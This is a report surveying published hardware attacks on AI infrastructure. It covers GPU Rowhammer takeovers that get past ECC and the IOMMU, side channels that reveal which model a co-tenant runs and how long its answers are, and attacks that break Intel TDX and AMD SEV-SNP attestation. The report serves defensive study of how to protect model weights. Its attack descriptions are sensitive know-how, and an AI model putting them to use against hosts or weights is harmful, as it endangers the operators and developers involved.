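The evidence for GPUBreach comes from a single card, which the conference's reviewers listed as a concern. GDDRHammer shows that other cards are also vulnerable to Rowhammer. Hu and colleagues tested 25 GPUs and got flips on 16 of 17 A6000s, but on none of the eight RTX 6000 cards from the newer Ada generation. In six hours on each vulnerable card, they found between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte of hammered memory, with an average of 1,032. GPUHammer's method produced an average of 44 on the same cards.

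*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, reports bit flips on another, cheaper card, the GeForce RTX 3060, which is common in desktop computers. Tom's Hardware gives the totals as 1,171 flips on the 3060 and 202 on an A6000. The researchers needed only one suitable flip to gain access to the GPU's memory.

### How far the attacks reach into the host

All three attacks can also spread from the GPU to the rest of the computer. How far they spread depends on the IOMMU, which restricts a GPU's access to main memory.

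Accounts of GDDRHammer are confusing about whether it needs the IOMMU to be off. Hu and colleagues write that it gives an ordinary program read and write access to all of the host's memory, after 63 seconds on average. *GPU Memory Exploits*, a joint web page by the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, mentions the requirement that the IOMMU be off only in its description of GeForge, which makes it look as if GDDRHammer works with the IOMMU on. Tom's Hardware writes that GeForge works "even when" the IOMMU is off, as though turning it off made the attack harder.

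GDDRHammer can reach all of host memory, but only on a machine whose IOMMU is disabled. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) states that both GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the host with the IOMMU disabled, and the slides for GeForge give the same condition. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a report that the IOMMU is disabled by default in the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer, and *GPUThor* describes this setting as common on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

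GPUBreach succeeds even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU must still let the GPU write to a few areas of main memory it uses to exchange messages with its driver. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver, which is part of the host's kernel, used values from these messages without checking them. An attacker who controls the GPU can send false values that make the driver overwrite other parts of the kernel's memory. The researchers used this to get a root shell, a command line with full administrator rights.

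This last step assumes the attacker has already learned certain kernel addresses through another side channel. Unlike the bit flips, it also relies on software flaws, so NVIDIA could block it by making the driver check whatever it receives from the GPU. The researchers confirmed that these flaws affected a wide range of driver versions and that the host takeover did not depend on the GPU model. On two cards where they could not produce real flips, they simulated them, and the rest of the attack worked.

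Like the CPU attacks, GPU Rowhammer matters even to a lab that doesn't share its hardware. A malicious software package on a researcher's workstation could use it to take control of the whole machine and gain access to any credentials there for the systems that hold frontier models.

### What ECC costs, and why clouds left it off

All the attacks up to this point ran with ECC off. Turning ECC on would have stopped them, because they produced too few bit flips for two to fall in the same 16 bytes. NVIDIA recommended enabling ECC in a security notice in July 2025.

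However, ECC's check bits take up 6.25% of ordinary memory on GDDR6 cards, or 3 gigabytes of an A6000's 48. Reading and writing them also takes time. In the GPUHammer study, Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3–10% on machine-learning benchmarks and a loss of up to 12% of memory bandwidth.

For a cloud that charges by the hour, this is a noticeable loss, and before 2025 nobody had shown that leaving ECC off was dangerous on these cards. GPUBreach found two unnamed cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. AWS and Google let customers switch ECC off inside their own virtual machines. GPUThor later used cards rented from a provider that gave customers no way to turn ECC on, so they could not have followed NVIDIA's notice.

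### Attacks that get through ECC

GPUThor, which appeared in August 2026, is a much more intense form of hammering. Earlier GPU attacks had spent much of their effort on keeping targeted refresh busy. The new method puts more of it into the rows that do the damage. The researchers tried it on four cards of the same generation, all with GDDR6, and hammered four banks of each for a day per bank. They ran GPUHammer's method on the same cards for comparison. With ECC off, the results were:

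| Card | Flips, GPUHammer's method | Flips, GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Time to take over, GPUHammer's method | Time to take over, GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

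The takeover times include the search for a usable flip, which used to be the slow part. Blacksmith, one of the strongest attacks on CPU memory, has achieved 550,000 flips per gigabyte on DDR4, and the A5000's rate is not far below that.

With so many flips, some fall close together. Across the four cards, the researchers counted 387 cases in which two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes, which is too many for ECC to correct, and two cases of three bits, which can also escape detection. Most of the double flips and both triple flips were on the A5000. The tests ran with ECC off, so these counts indicate the errors ECC would have had to handle.

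The researchers could test ECC itself only on the A6000 because the other three cards were rented. On that card, they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it silently "corrected" into wrong data. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gives root access on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper shows this for only one.

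An attacker who only wants to disrupt service can do so with the detected errors alone. Each one stops every program on the card until someone resets it, and they occurred about once an hour. A cloud provider typically needs around 20 minutes to get such a machine running again, so the researchers estimate that a persistent attacker could keep it out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. The card also retires a memory row after each such error, and it has only a few spares. Within 18 hours, the A6000 qualified for replacement under warranty, according to its error records. This would be an expensive nuisance for a lab, but it would not put weights at risk.

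With ECC on, taking over the machine is harder but still feasible. The search for suitable flips took four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes. After an error is detected, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver shuts it down, and programs can still use the corrupted data. If the flips are in a page table, that is long enough for an attacker to access the host's memory and gain root. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in usable positions. The attack works only with the IOMMU off, because the more elaborate GPUBreach method, which gets around the IOMMU, takes too long.

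The silent error had no such limit. The hardware recorded a successful correction and the GPU carried on, so the researchers could apply the GPUBreach method in full and gain root with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Sorted by these two settings, the published takeovers of a host are:

| | IOMMU off | IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|
| ECC off | GDDRHammer, GeForge | GPUBreach |
| ECC on | GPUThor, using detected errors | GPUThor, using one silent error |

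The setting in the bottom right corner matters most for a careful operator, and the evidence for it is one error on one card. That error shows that the combination can fail, but it is little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed. The team hammered only four of the card's roughly 384 banks, so the card may contain many more such errors, or the researchers may have been lucky to find this one.

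### Does any of this apply to frontier models?

Every successful attack so far has been on GDDR6 cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. Frontier models run on accelerators with HBM, where every published attempt has failed. GPUHammer found no flips in four banks of an A100. GPUThor, using a far stronger method, found none on an A30, another server GPU with HBM. It also found none on cards with GDDR6X or on newer GDDR6 cards, including the L4 and L40.

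It is debatable how reassuring this is. GPUThor tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of these additional cards, and neither study lists an H100 or any Blackwell accelerator among the GPUs it tested. HBM cells can also be disturbed. GPUHammer cites laboratory work in which researchers attached HBM2 chips to special test equipment and saw flips after about 20,000 activations, compared with about 12,300 on the A6000. Something in a complete GPU therefore prevents or hides the flips, perhaps better targeted refresh or the ECC built into the memory chips. According to GPUBreach, NVIDIA's 2025 notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer may affect.

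The history of GDDR6 is also a reason for caution about memory in which no flips have been found. In early 2025 there were no known flips on discrete GPUs, and the first study found eight. Little more than a year later, a better method produced tens of thousands on the same model of card. When today's methods find no flips, the reason may be partly the limits of those methods. However, the laptop RTX 3080 and the Ada cards have withstood several increasingly strong attempts, so a better hammering method won't necessarily work on every chip.

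The dispute about the A100 is mostly about what would happen if flips were possible. The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams say their attacks do not currently affect the A100 or H100, because ECC inside the memory chips probably hides single flips. In the GPUThor paper, Lin and colleagues argue that the A100 and later server GPUs rely on the same class of error correction as the workstation cards, so silent triple-bit errors would still allow a takeover. These GPUs can confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, which makes it harder to crash other users' work, but they cannot confine an error they do not detect. The Next Web treats the question as open and notes that NVIDIA has not answered it.

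The two positions are compatible. The GPUThor argument shows that the A100's error correction would not be a sufficient defence by itself, but not that anyone can produce three flips in the same small group of bits on an A100, or even one. Until somebody does, a Rowhammer takeover of an A100 is hypothetical, though a lab would be unwise to assume it will stay that way for as long as the hardware is in use.

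HBM also cannot protect the weights while they are still in the host's memory. The GPUThor paper lists *PRowhammer* (Shukla, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which concerns bit flips that propagate from CPU to GPU, among attacks on machine-learning models. Checking the weights after they reach GPU memory, and not only when they leave the disk, would catch such a change.

### NVIDIA's current advice

In August 2026 NVIDIA issued a new notice that, according to The Next Web, advises customers to turn on ECC and the IOMMU together, monitor the GPU's error reports and restrict untrusted workloads. NVIDIA also says that the GPUThor method produced no bit flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e.

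This seems sound but incomplete. With ECC, a takeover that would take about a minute needs days of preparation, and the IOMMU then leaves only silent errors as a route to the host. An operator may also notice days of hammering, because a card that normally corrects almost no errors will suddenly correct many. But Lin and colleagues point out that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops rising. A silent error is either missing from the records or logged as a successful correction, so monitoring can reveal hammering but cannot confirm that the data is intact.

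Restricting untrusted workloads is the hardest part of the advice for an AI developer to follow, because machine-learning work consists largely of running other people's code on GPUs. The attacks require only the access to the card that an ordinary program has.

According to The Next Web, the researchers say a complete fix requires new hardware, such as memory that can correct several flipped bits at once or that counts the activations of every row instead of sampling them. Cards already in use will therefore not get one, but software could make them harder to exploit. The GPUBreach team suggests that NVIDIA's driver keep page tables in a separate region of memory, away from rows that users can hammer. The weights would still be open to corruption, but attackers would find it much harder to use a flipped bit to copy the model.

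## How do GPUs leak data from one user to another?

GPUs can also leak data without any bit flips. On some GPUs, one user can read data left over from the previous user. More often, data leaks through a side channel in a component that two users share, such as a cache or a link.

An attacker might learn that someone is running a model, which model it is or how it is designed, what users ask and what the model answers, or the weights themselves. These leaks differ greatly in the harm they cause and in the evidence for them.

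### Memory that nobody cleared

GPUs began as graphics chips, and for years few people worried about the data that programs left in GPU memory. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) showed that this data could be sensitive. It recovered images from uncleared memory, including one that revealed the address of a web page the user had open.

*LeftoverLocals* (2024), from the US security company Trail of Bits, is the best-known case involving a language model. Each processing unit in a GPU has a small, fast scratchpad called local memory. On the affected GPUs, nothing reliably erased this memory when one program's turn ended, so the next program could read what was left. Data could leak between users and between containers without leaving a log entry.

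The researchers demonstrated the leak on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a gaming card with about 5.5 megabytes of local memory. The victim was chatting with a seven-billion-parameter model through llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. The model had 33 layers, and the attacker could read the scratchpads after each one:

33 layers × 5.5 megabytes ≈ 181 megabytes per query

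About 80 megabytes of the leaked data were fragments of weights. The attacker could use these to identify which public model the victim was running, then download that model in full. The attacker also captured the numbers entering the model's last layer, only about 4 kilobytes at a time, and used the downloaded weights to do the last step of the calculation. This reproduced the chatbot's answers, apart from an occasional missing, repeated or wrong word.

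For the demonstration, the researchers made the attack easier by replacing one of llama.cpp's routines with a more conventional version. The attack also relied on the model being public. With a closed model, the attacker would have the 4 kilobytes of leaked data but not the 128-megabyte weight matrix needed to turn that data into words.

An attacker could not recover the full weights this way. Many layers had hundreds of megabytes of weights and inputs, but only about 2.5 megabytes of weights from each layer stayed in the scratchpads. The total, 80 megabytes, is less than 2% of the model, and further queries would probably expose many of the same fragments again.

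Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers and found the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google also found it on some Imagination GPUs. Trail of Bits found no leak on Intel's GPUs, and Arm and NVIDIA confirmed that their products were unaffected. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, also reports no leak on NVIDIA devices. NVIDIA may have dealt with the problem earlier, because academics had found similar leaks on its GPUs years before.

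Apple fixed the problem in its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked in January 2024. Qualcomm patched some devices. AMD's response matters most for data centres, because its bulletin, *GPU Memory Leaks*, lists mitigations for Instinct accelerators, from the MI210 to the MI300X, as well as for gaming cards. AMD created an operating mode that stops programs from running side by side on the GPU and clears registers between them. The mode is off by default, and AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that several programs would otherwise use at once. Anyone sharing an AMD accelerator therefore has to check whether the administrator turned it on. The fixes have also been slow to arrive. AMD began releasing them in May 2024, and in July 2025 the bulletin still gave October 2025 as the target date for some graphics cards.

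AMD has since disclosed two related flaws. One leaves data in registers, and AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* offers the same optional mode to address it. The other sounds more serious for model weights because it affects global memory, where a GPU keeps them. According to AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*, AMD's Linux drivers did not clear this memory sufficiently, so another program on the same GPU could read what remained. Linux kernel versions 6.10 and later include a fix. AMD lists its Instinct accelerators as unaffected and reports no theft of weights, but a model on a Radeon card could in principle have been exposed in much larger pieces than LeftoverLocals obtained.

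### Leaks through caches, links and compression

Clearing memory does not help against leaks through hardware that two users are using at the same time. If a victim's data pushes an attacker's data out of a shared cache, the attacker's next read of that data takes longer, and the attacker can infer something about the victim's activity from the delay.

*Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) extended this kind of attack from one GPU to another in NVIDIA's Pascal and Volta DGX servers. The attacker and victim used different GPUs in the same server, but the attacker could access memory on the victim's GPU. This let the attacker observe that GPU's cache and learn the pattern of the victim's memory accesses. Those GPU generations had no hardware partitioning that could have separated the attacker from the victim.

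The links between GPUs also leak data. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez et al., 2025) studied NVLink on a server with eight P100 GPUs and on Google Cloud machines with eight V100s. When two programs send data over the same link, each slows the other down. NVIDIA's performance counters, which help programmers tune their software, also included other users' traffic. With these, the researchers could tell which of 18 applications, including deep-learning models, a victim was running, with up to 97.8% accuracy.

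Zhang and colleagues also found a leak between two virtual machines on Google Cloud that had separate GPUs and did not communicate. An NVLink connection still joined the GPUs, and the attacker could read its traffic counters by installing an older driver in their own virtual machine. The attacker used these counters to identify which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was rendering, with a score above 88%. The counters show how much data crosses the link, but not the data itself, and the researchers tested only the first two generations of NVLink.

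GPUs can also leak data through compression. Most modern GPUs automatically compress graphics data to save memory bandwidth, and the amount they save depends on the image. In 2023, a malicious web page could exploit this in Google Chrome to reconstruct pixels from another page, and one demonstration recovered a visitor's Wikipedia username. GPUs from all six manufacturers tested showed at least preliminary signs of the problem. However, this leak concerns images, and nobody has used it to obtain anything from an AI model.

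Cloud customers who rent part of a GPU often do so through NVIDIA's vGPU, which gives each virtual machine its own share of GPU memory while the machines take turns using the processors. The machines also take turns using the GPU's translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), which store recently used page-table entries. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) used traces in these buffers on an A10, a common choice for shared cloud GPUs, to identify web pages open on another customer's virtual desktop with up to 91% accuracy. They also detected hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2. NVIDIA decided this was not a bug but said newer GPUs would isolate the buffers better.

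### What partitioning separates

The obvious defence is to give each user separate hardware. NVIDIA's products do this to very different degrees, as the accounts by Jin and colleagues, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Veiled Pathways*, and by Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Behind Bars*, make clear:

| Arrangement | What each user has alone | What users still share |
|---|---|---|
| vGPU with time-sharing | A portion of GPU memory | Processors (in turn), caches, TLBs |
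| Multi-Process Service | A quota of processors and memory | Caches, memory bandwidth, scheduler, video engines |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Processors, cache slices, memory controllers and channels, copy engines | The PCIe link to the host and, in containers, the driver |
| Separate GPUs in one server | The entire GPU | Host memory, and sometimes NVLink |

MIG is by far the strongest way to share a single GPU, and most of the older cache attacks fail against it, but it has more gaps than NVIDIA's description suggests. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that partitions on Ampere GPUs still shared the last level of TLB. According to Gu and colleagues, an attacker could use this to identify an image-recognition model, but only while the victim was loading it. NVIDIA says it has closed this leak on Hopper, the next generation.

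Gu and colleagues then found a different leak on Hopper's H100 and H200. Separate cache slices stop users from pushing out each other's data. But GPUs sometimes issue memory barriers, which are commands that keep memory operations in the right order, and a barrier in one partition slightly delays certain reads in all the others. A Hopper GPU issues barriers every time a program starts a new calculation. A language model starts thousands of calculations for each answer, in a timing pattern that depends on the model's design.

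The researchers, working from another partition, had about a 94% success rate at identifying which of 20 language models a victim was running, compared with 5% for guessing. They could also estimate how many words an answer contained. A model processes the whole prompt and then generates its answer one token at a time, so generation time is proportional to the answer's length. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, they determined the exact length of answers between 30 and 100 tokens with 97.4% accuracy. On the older A100 and A30, barriers could still serve as a covert channel, but the attack on language models did not work because starting a calculation on those GPUs issues no barriers.

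The GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU to an Arm processor, leaks data in another way. It counts how often the GPU uses each area of the processor's memory and moves busy areas into the GPU's own memory. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that all MIG partitions share one pool of 256 counters, and that the driver handles moves from every partition in the same queue. By timing their own moves, they identified which of 20 language models a neighbour was running with up to 94% accuracy and estimated the number of tokens processed to within 4.6 tokens on average. A classifier trained on one provider's machine was still right 72% of the time on another provider's, so an attacker could do most of the preparation elsewhere.

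NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and because customers who do not trust each other do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not require a shared NVLink. The NVBleed result on Google Cloud also casts some doubt on NVIDIA's claim about sharing, at least for older machines. The point about coarseness is harder to dismiss, since a token count reveals much less than the text of a conversation would.

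The length estimates also assume that the model answers one request at a time. Busy services process many requests together, so an attacker sees a mix of lengths and can't tell which belongs to which user. Gu and colleagues expect people to use MIG mostly for services with little traffic, where single requests are common. A lab might run smaller models, such as those that screen users' requests, on partitioned GPUs, but its frontier models are far too large for that.

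### Separate GPUs in the same server

Even giving each user a whole GPU does not completely isolate them. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (November 2026), Song, Cao and colleagues gave the attacker and victim separate GPUs with no NVLink between them, but both GPUs exchanged data with the same host memory. When the victim's GPU wrote to many different places in that memory, the attacker's reads of its own data slowed by tens or hundreds of nanoseconds.

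For five language models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, an attacker could use the length of these slowdowns to rank answers from shortest to longest almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99). The attacker could also tell refusals from answers with up to 95.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, for models that refuse in a sentence or two but otherwise answer at length. The attacker could therefore learn that someone had made a request the model refused, without seeing the request.

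The attack needs a victim process that keeps writing to host memory, as happens when a model is too large for the GPU's memory and overflows into the host's. It failed on about a third of new victim processes. It also failed against vLLM, a widely used serving program, in a realistic configuration that sent data to the host in short bursts. The experiments used workstation and server cards from NVIDIA's RTX line, not accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

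The leak disappeared when the researchers switched off the IOMMU, whose address lookups seem to cause most of the delay. Switching it off is unsafe for operators, because the IOMMU also keeps most GPU Rowhammer attacks from reaching the host. Placing customers on separate memory controllers is safer, and it cut the victim's effect on the attacker's reads to less than a nanosecond.

Several of these leaks also work as covert channels. Their speeds range from 20 bits per second between separate GPUs to about 70,000 over NVLink, and reach up to 15,500 between MIG partitions on the GH200. A program that had already obtained a 256-bit encryption key could pass it on in 13 seconds over the slowest channel, but sending a terabyte of weights would take over three years even on the fastest.

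### From watching a model to copying it

Sorted by what the attacker learns, the published results on AI models look like this:

| What the attacker learns | Shown on data-centre accelerators | Shown on other GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| That a model is running | P100 and V100 (Zhang and colleagues) | RTX cards (Song and colleagues) |
| Which known model it is | H100 and H200 (Gu and colleagues), GH200 (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | AMD gaming card (Trail of Bits) |
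| Length of an answer | H100, GH200 | RTX cards |
| Text of an answer | No | AMD gaming card |
| Weights | No | Fragments on the AMD gaming card; layers of a small network on an embedded board |

The attacks on Hopper GPUs identify a model by comparing a victim's timing with recordings of models that the attacker has already run. This works for the 20 open models on the list, but an attacker cannot make such recordings of a lab's unreleased model, so they could tell at most which known model it resembles. Working out an unfamiliar architecture, including the number and sizes of its layers, is a harder problem that these studies did not attempt on large language models.

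Software is probably the bigger threat to the text of conversations. Programs that serve models often store intermediate results for text they have processed and reuse them when another request begins the same way, so the second request gets its first word sooner. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes two attacks, PromptPeek and InputSnatch, that use this timing difference to reconstruct other users' prompts. The attacker doesn't need to run code on the victim's GPU, and better hardware would not stop either attack. Operators can prevent both by not reusing results between users, though this makes responses somewhat slower.

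Recovering weights through a side channel has so far required physical access. *BarraCUDA* (2023) obtained weights and biases (numbers that a network adds to its weighted sums) from the electromagnetic emissions of a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA board for devices such as robots and cameras. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attacker needed to place a probe precisely beside the GPU, know the network's architecture, and choose its inputs. The researchers recorded about 15 million measurements over ten days, then tested guesses for each weight against them.

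This attack proves that a GPU's emissions depend on the weights closely enough to reveal them. But the target was a convolutional network, the kind used for recognising images, on a very small GPU. The attack would probably be harder on a frontier model running on H100s, because each chip has 132 processing units whose simultaneous emissions would overlap, and because the model serves many users at once. It also requires holding a probe against the GPU for ten days, and someone with that much access to a lab's hardware could presumably steal the weights more easily another way.

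On the published evidence, a co-tenant on a data-centre GPU can learn about how a model is used but cannot copy the model without a stronger flaw, such as the flipped page-table bits that let GPUBreach read out complete weights on a workstation card. This may be partly because few people have looked for ways to copy models. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of this research, called the security of language models running across several GPUs largely unexplored, and the newer attacks on language models described here still target small ones. Gu and colleagues could not test AMD's counterpart to MIG on the MI300X because they had no access to the hardware.

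## Does confidential computing protect weights from whoever runs the server?

Several AI labs serve models from data centres they do not own. The company that runs a server controls its hypervisor, drivers and firmware, so it can read a customer's memory without a side channel. Ordinary isolation doesn't prevent this, because it only protects customers from each other.

Confidential computing is the main technical way to protect weights from whoever runs the server, and RAND's report on securing weights lists it among its urgent recommendations for frontier labs. Designs like OpenAI's and the one from Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that the host be unable to read the weights while the model runs, and that the lab be able to verify remotely that a machine is genuine before sending it the decryption key. Since October 2025, researchers have broken both protections on current server chips.

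### Encryption, access control and attestation

Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization-Secure Nested Paging) turn an ordinary virtual machine into a confidential one, which the hypervisor can start and stop but should not be able to read. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a small region inside a single program. NVIDIA Confidential Computing extends the protected zone from the processor to the GPU.

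All the processor designs encrypt data on its way to main memory and decrypt it on the way back, using keys that never leave the chip. Someone who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. But encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from overwriting or moving that ciphertext, so the hardware also controls access. On AMD's chips, a security co-processor fills in a table when the server starts, recording who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. Intel encrypts the page tables of a protected machine and lets only a trusted piece of firmware edit them. NVIDIA relies mainly on access control to protect data in the GPU's own memory.

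Attestation starts with a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software that a protected machine loads at launch. Changing any part of that software changes the fingerprint. The chip puts the measurement in a report and signs the report with a secret key, which a chain of certificates links to the manufacturer. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and compare the measurement with the one they expect. The GPU signs a separate report.

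The move to large servers weakened the encryption. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, explain that the version of SGX for personal computers covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. That version could not have held a frontier model, but to cover a terabyte Intel gave up some of its protections. Two of the losses matter here:

- The encryption became deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees a ciphertext twice knows that the value has returned, and can gradually learn which ciphertext stands for which value.
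- The processor can no longer tell whether data is fresh. If somebody prevents a new value from reaching memory, the old one still decrypts perfectly.

AMD's SEV-SNP has both weaknesses too.

### How a lab can release a key to an approved machine

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for AI developers whose customers want to run a model on infrastructure they control, such as a national cloud. The standard follows the same pattern as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, but uses a key broker instead of the key management service.

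According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the protected software first asks the broker for a challenge, a value the broker uses only once. The processor then produces signed evidence that ties together the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary key for the reply. The GPU does the same if the developer requires it. The broker checks that the signatures and certificates are valid, that the certificates haven't been revoked and that the evidence is recent. It sends the decryption key, encrypted with the temporary key, only if everything matches the developer's conditions.

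The challenge stops an attacker from replaying an old report, and the temporary key stops an eavesdropper from using the broker's reply. A report can also include the version of the chip's security firmware. *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, AMD's bulletin on an earlier flaw called Fabricked, lists the lowest version that includes the fix for each affected processor. A key service can therefore refuse a server whose operator has not installed the fix.

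All of this depends on the report being true. The broker never sees the machine, only a signature.

### Skyfall: an attacker who controls the hypervisor

The attack that requires the least access became public in November 2026. *SKYFALL*, a paper from ETH Zurich and Google, showed that privileged software on AMD processors can read data that a confidential virtual machine leaves inside the processor. The attack builds on the Transient Scheduler Attacks, AMD flaws that let software read data from the core it runs on. AMD had already issued mitigations for those flaws, but they had gaps. For example, a hypervisor can cause the processor to leave part of a confidential virtual machine's saved state in its cache without the usual clean-up.

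The team recovered the contents of a protected machine's registers and, from a test machine, a disk-encryption key. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers made the key easier to recover by changing the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could use a known technique to wait for that moment without the victim's help. Skyfall also has a limited ability to read a protected machine's memory.

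This is unlikely to yield a terabyte of weights, but it could yield the key that decrypts them, because in the ordinary design the protected machine receives that key and uses it on the CPU. The tests used AMD's EPYC server processors. AMD accepted the finding, gave it an official vulnerability number and listed microcode to fix it, though customers have to wait for their server maker to deliver the complete update.

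Skyfall also recovered decrypted AMD microcode patches and data from System Management Mode, a part of the processor's firmware that even the operating system cannot normally see. Neither contains model weights, but the results suggest that the flaw is in how the chip finds data in its cache generally, not in SEV-SNP alone.

### Mior: control of the firmware as well

Mior, which appeared the same week, lets the attacker do much more but requires more access. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS and have a device, such as a graphics card, plugged into the server.

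*Mior* (2026), by another team at ETH Zurich, describes an attack on the table in which AMD's chips record who owns each page of memory. While the server was starting up, the attack diverted the security co-processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controlled. The start-up checks passed, but part of the real table was never filled in, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then change the protections at will.

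The researchers turned on debugging for a confidential virtual machine configured to prohibit it, then used AMD's own debugging commands to read and change the machine's memory. The Hacker News reports that this worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, so the chip signed reports describing the harmless software while the malicious software was running.

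The tests used a single EPYC 9135 from AMD's recent Zen 5 generation. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may be vulnerable but had no machine to test them on. An optional feature called ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory, made no difference.

Mior requires control of the BIOS, which the operator of a data centre has because it installs the BIOS. AMD explicitly tells customers that SEV-SNP does not require them to trust the BIOS, so Mior violates a security guarantee AMD made. AMD has responded with new security firmware and plans to supply the rest of the fix to server makers in December 2026.

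Mior is also one of a series of attacks. *RMPocalypse* (2025) corrupted the same table on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors and showed four ways to use the corruption to break SEV-SNP's guarantees, including forging attestation. Fabricked also corrupted the table, by a different route. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) read and wrote memory inside a fully attested virtual machine by misconfiguring the hardware that connects the security co-processor to the rest of the chip. According to the Mior team, AMD's fix for Fabricked does not affect Mior.

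More such flaws probably exist. The co-processor depends on connections and settings that untrusted firmware helps to configure, and researchers keep finding settings that nobody had thought to lock. All four attacks target AMD's chips, but that is weak evidence that Intel's design is more secure, because much of the work comes from one university whose researchers have focused on AMD.

### TEE.fail and DDRop: a small board on the memory bus

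The remaining attacks require the attacker to open the server and place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. The interposer can observe or disturb the traffic to main memory. The attacker also has to control the server's software.

Experts used to think this kind of attack required a laboratory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment. For their own attack, TEE.fail, which they disclosed in October 2025, they built a working set-up from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. TEE.fail was the first such attack on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

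TEE.fail is a passive attack that records encrypted data without altering it. Because the encryption is deterministic, Chuang and colleagues could match the recorded ciphertexts with known values and work out secrets that the processor was using. On a fifth-generation Intel Xeon machine that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date, they recovered the key at the root of Intel's attestation. With that key, they could sign any TDX or SGX report on any computer, with no protection running. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, adds that one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

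AMD's Zen 5 processors were also vulnerable. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine on Zen 5 with ciphertext hiding enabled. They do not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

Without attacking NVIDIA's GPU directly, the researchers found that they could present a GPU attestation report from a different computer as if it came from their own. Together with the forged Intel reports, this let them run GPU workloads without protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. One of the two applications they tested was a front end for a language model. In such a deployment, a developer would see evidence of a protected GPU and might send the weights to an unprotected one.

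DDRop, published in September 2026, goes further because it changes what is in memory. Its interposer drops selected writes, so the processor reads an old value and treats it as the new one. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of parts at $159, excluding design and assembly. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down to work, which an operator might notice. This one runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes.

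The researchers used DDRop to take control of a protected machine's page tables on Intel TDX, which gave them access to any physical address. They read a victim's memory and put the victim into debug mode. Each attempt at the latter had a 50% chance of success, so if the attempts are independent, five of them would succeed about 97% of the time:

1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.97

The attackers copied the memory in plaintext and then restored the original settings, and the victim's attestation status did not change. They also launched their own virtual machine and gave it a legitimate machine's measurement, so it passed remote attestation.

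The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, rather than only read from it. The attacks on a victim's memory worked in TDX's default mode. Intel's stronger optional mode would prevent them, but an attacker can forge their own attestation in either mode. DDRop can feed old data to machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, but the team claims to have forged attestation only on Intel.

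Side by side, the results look like this:

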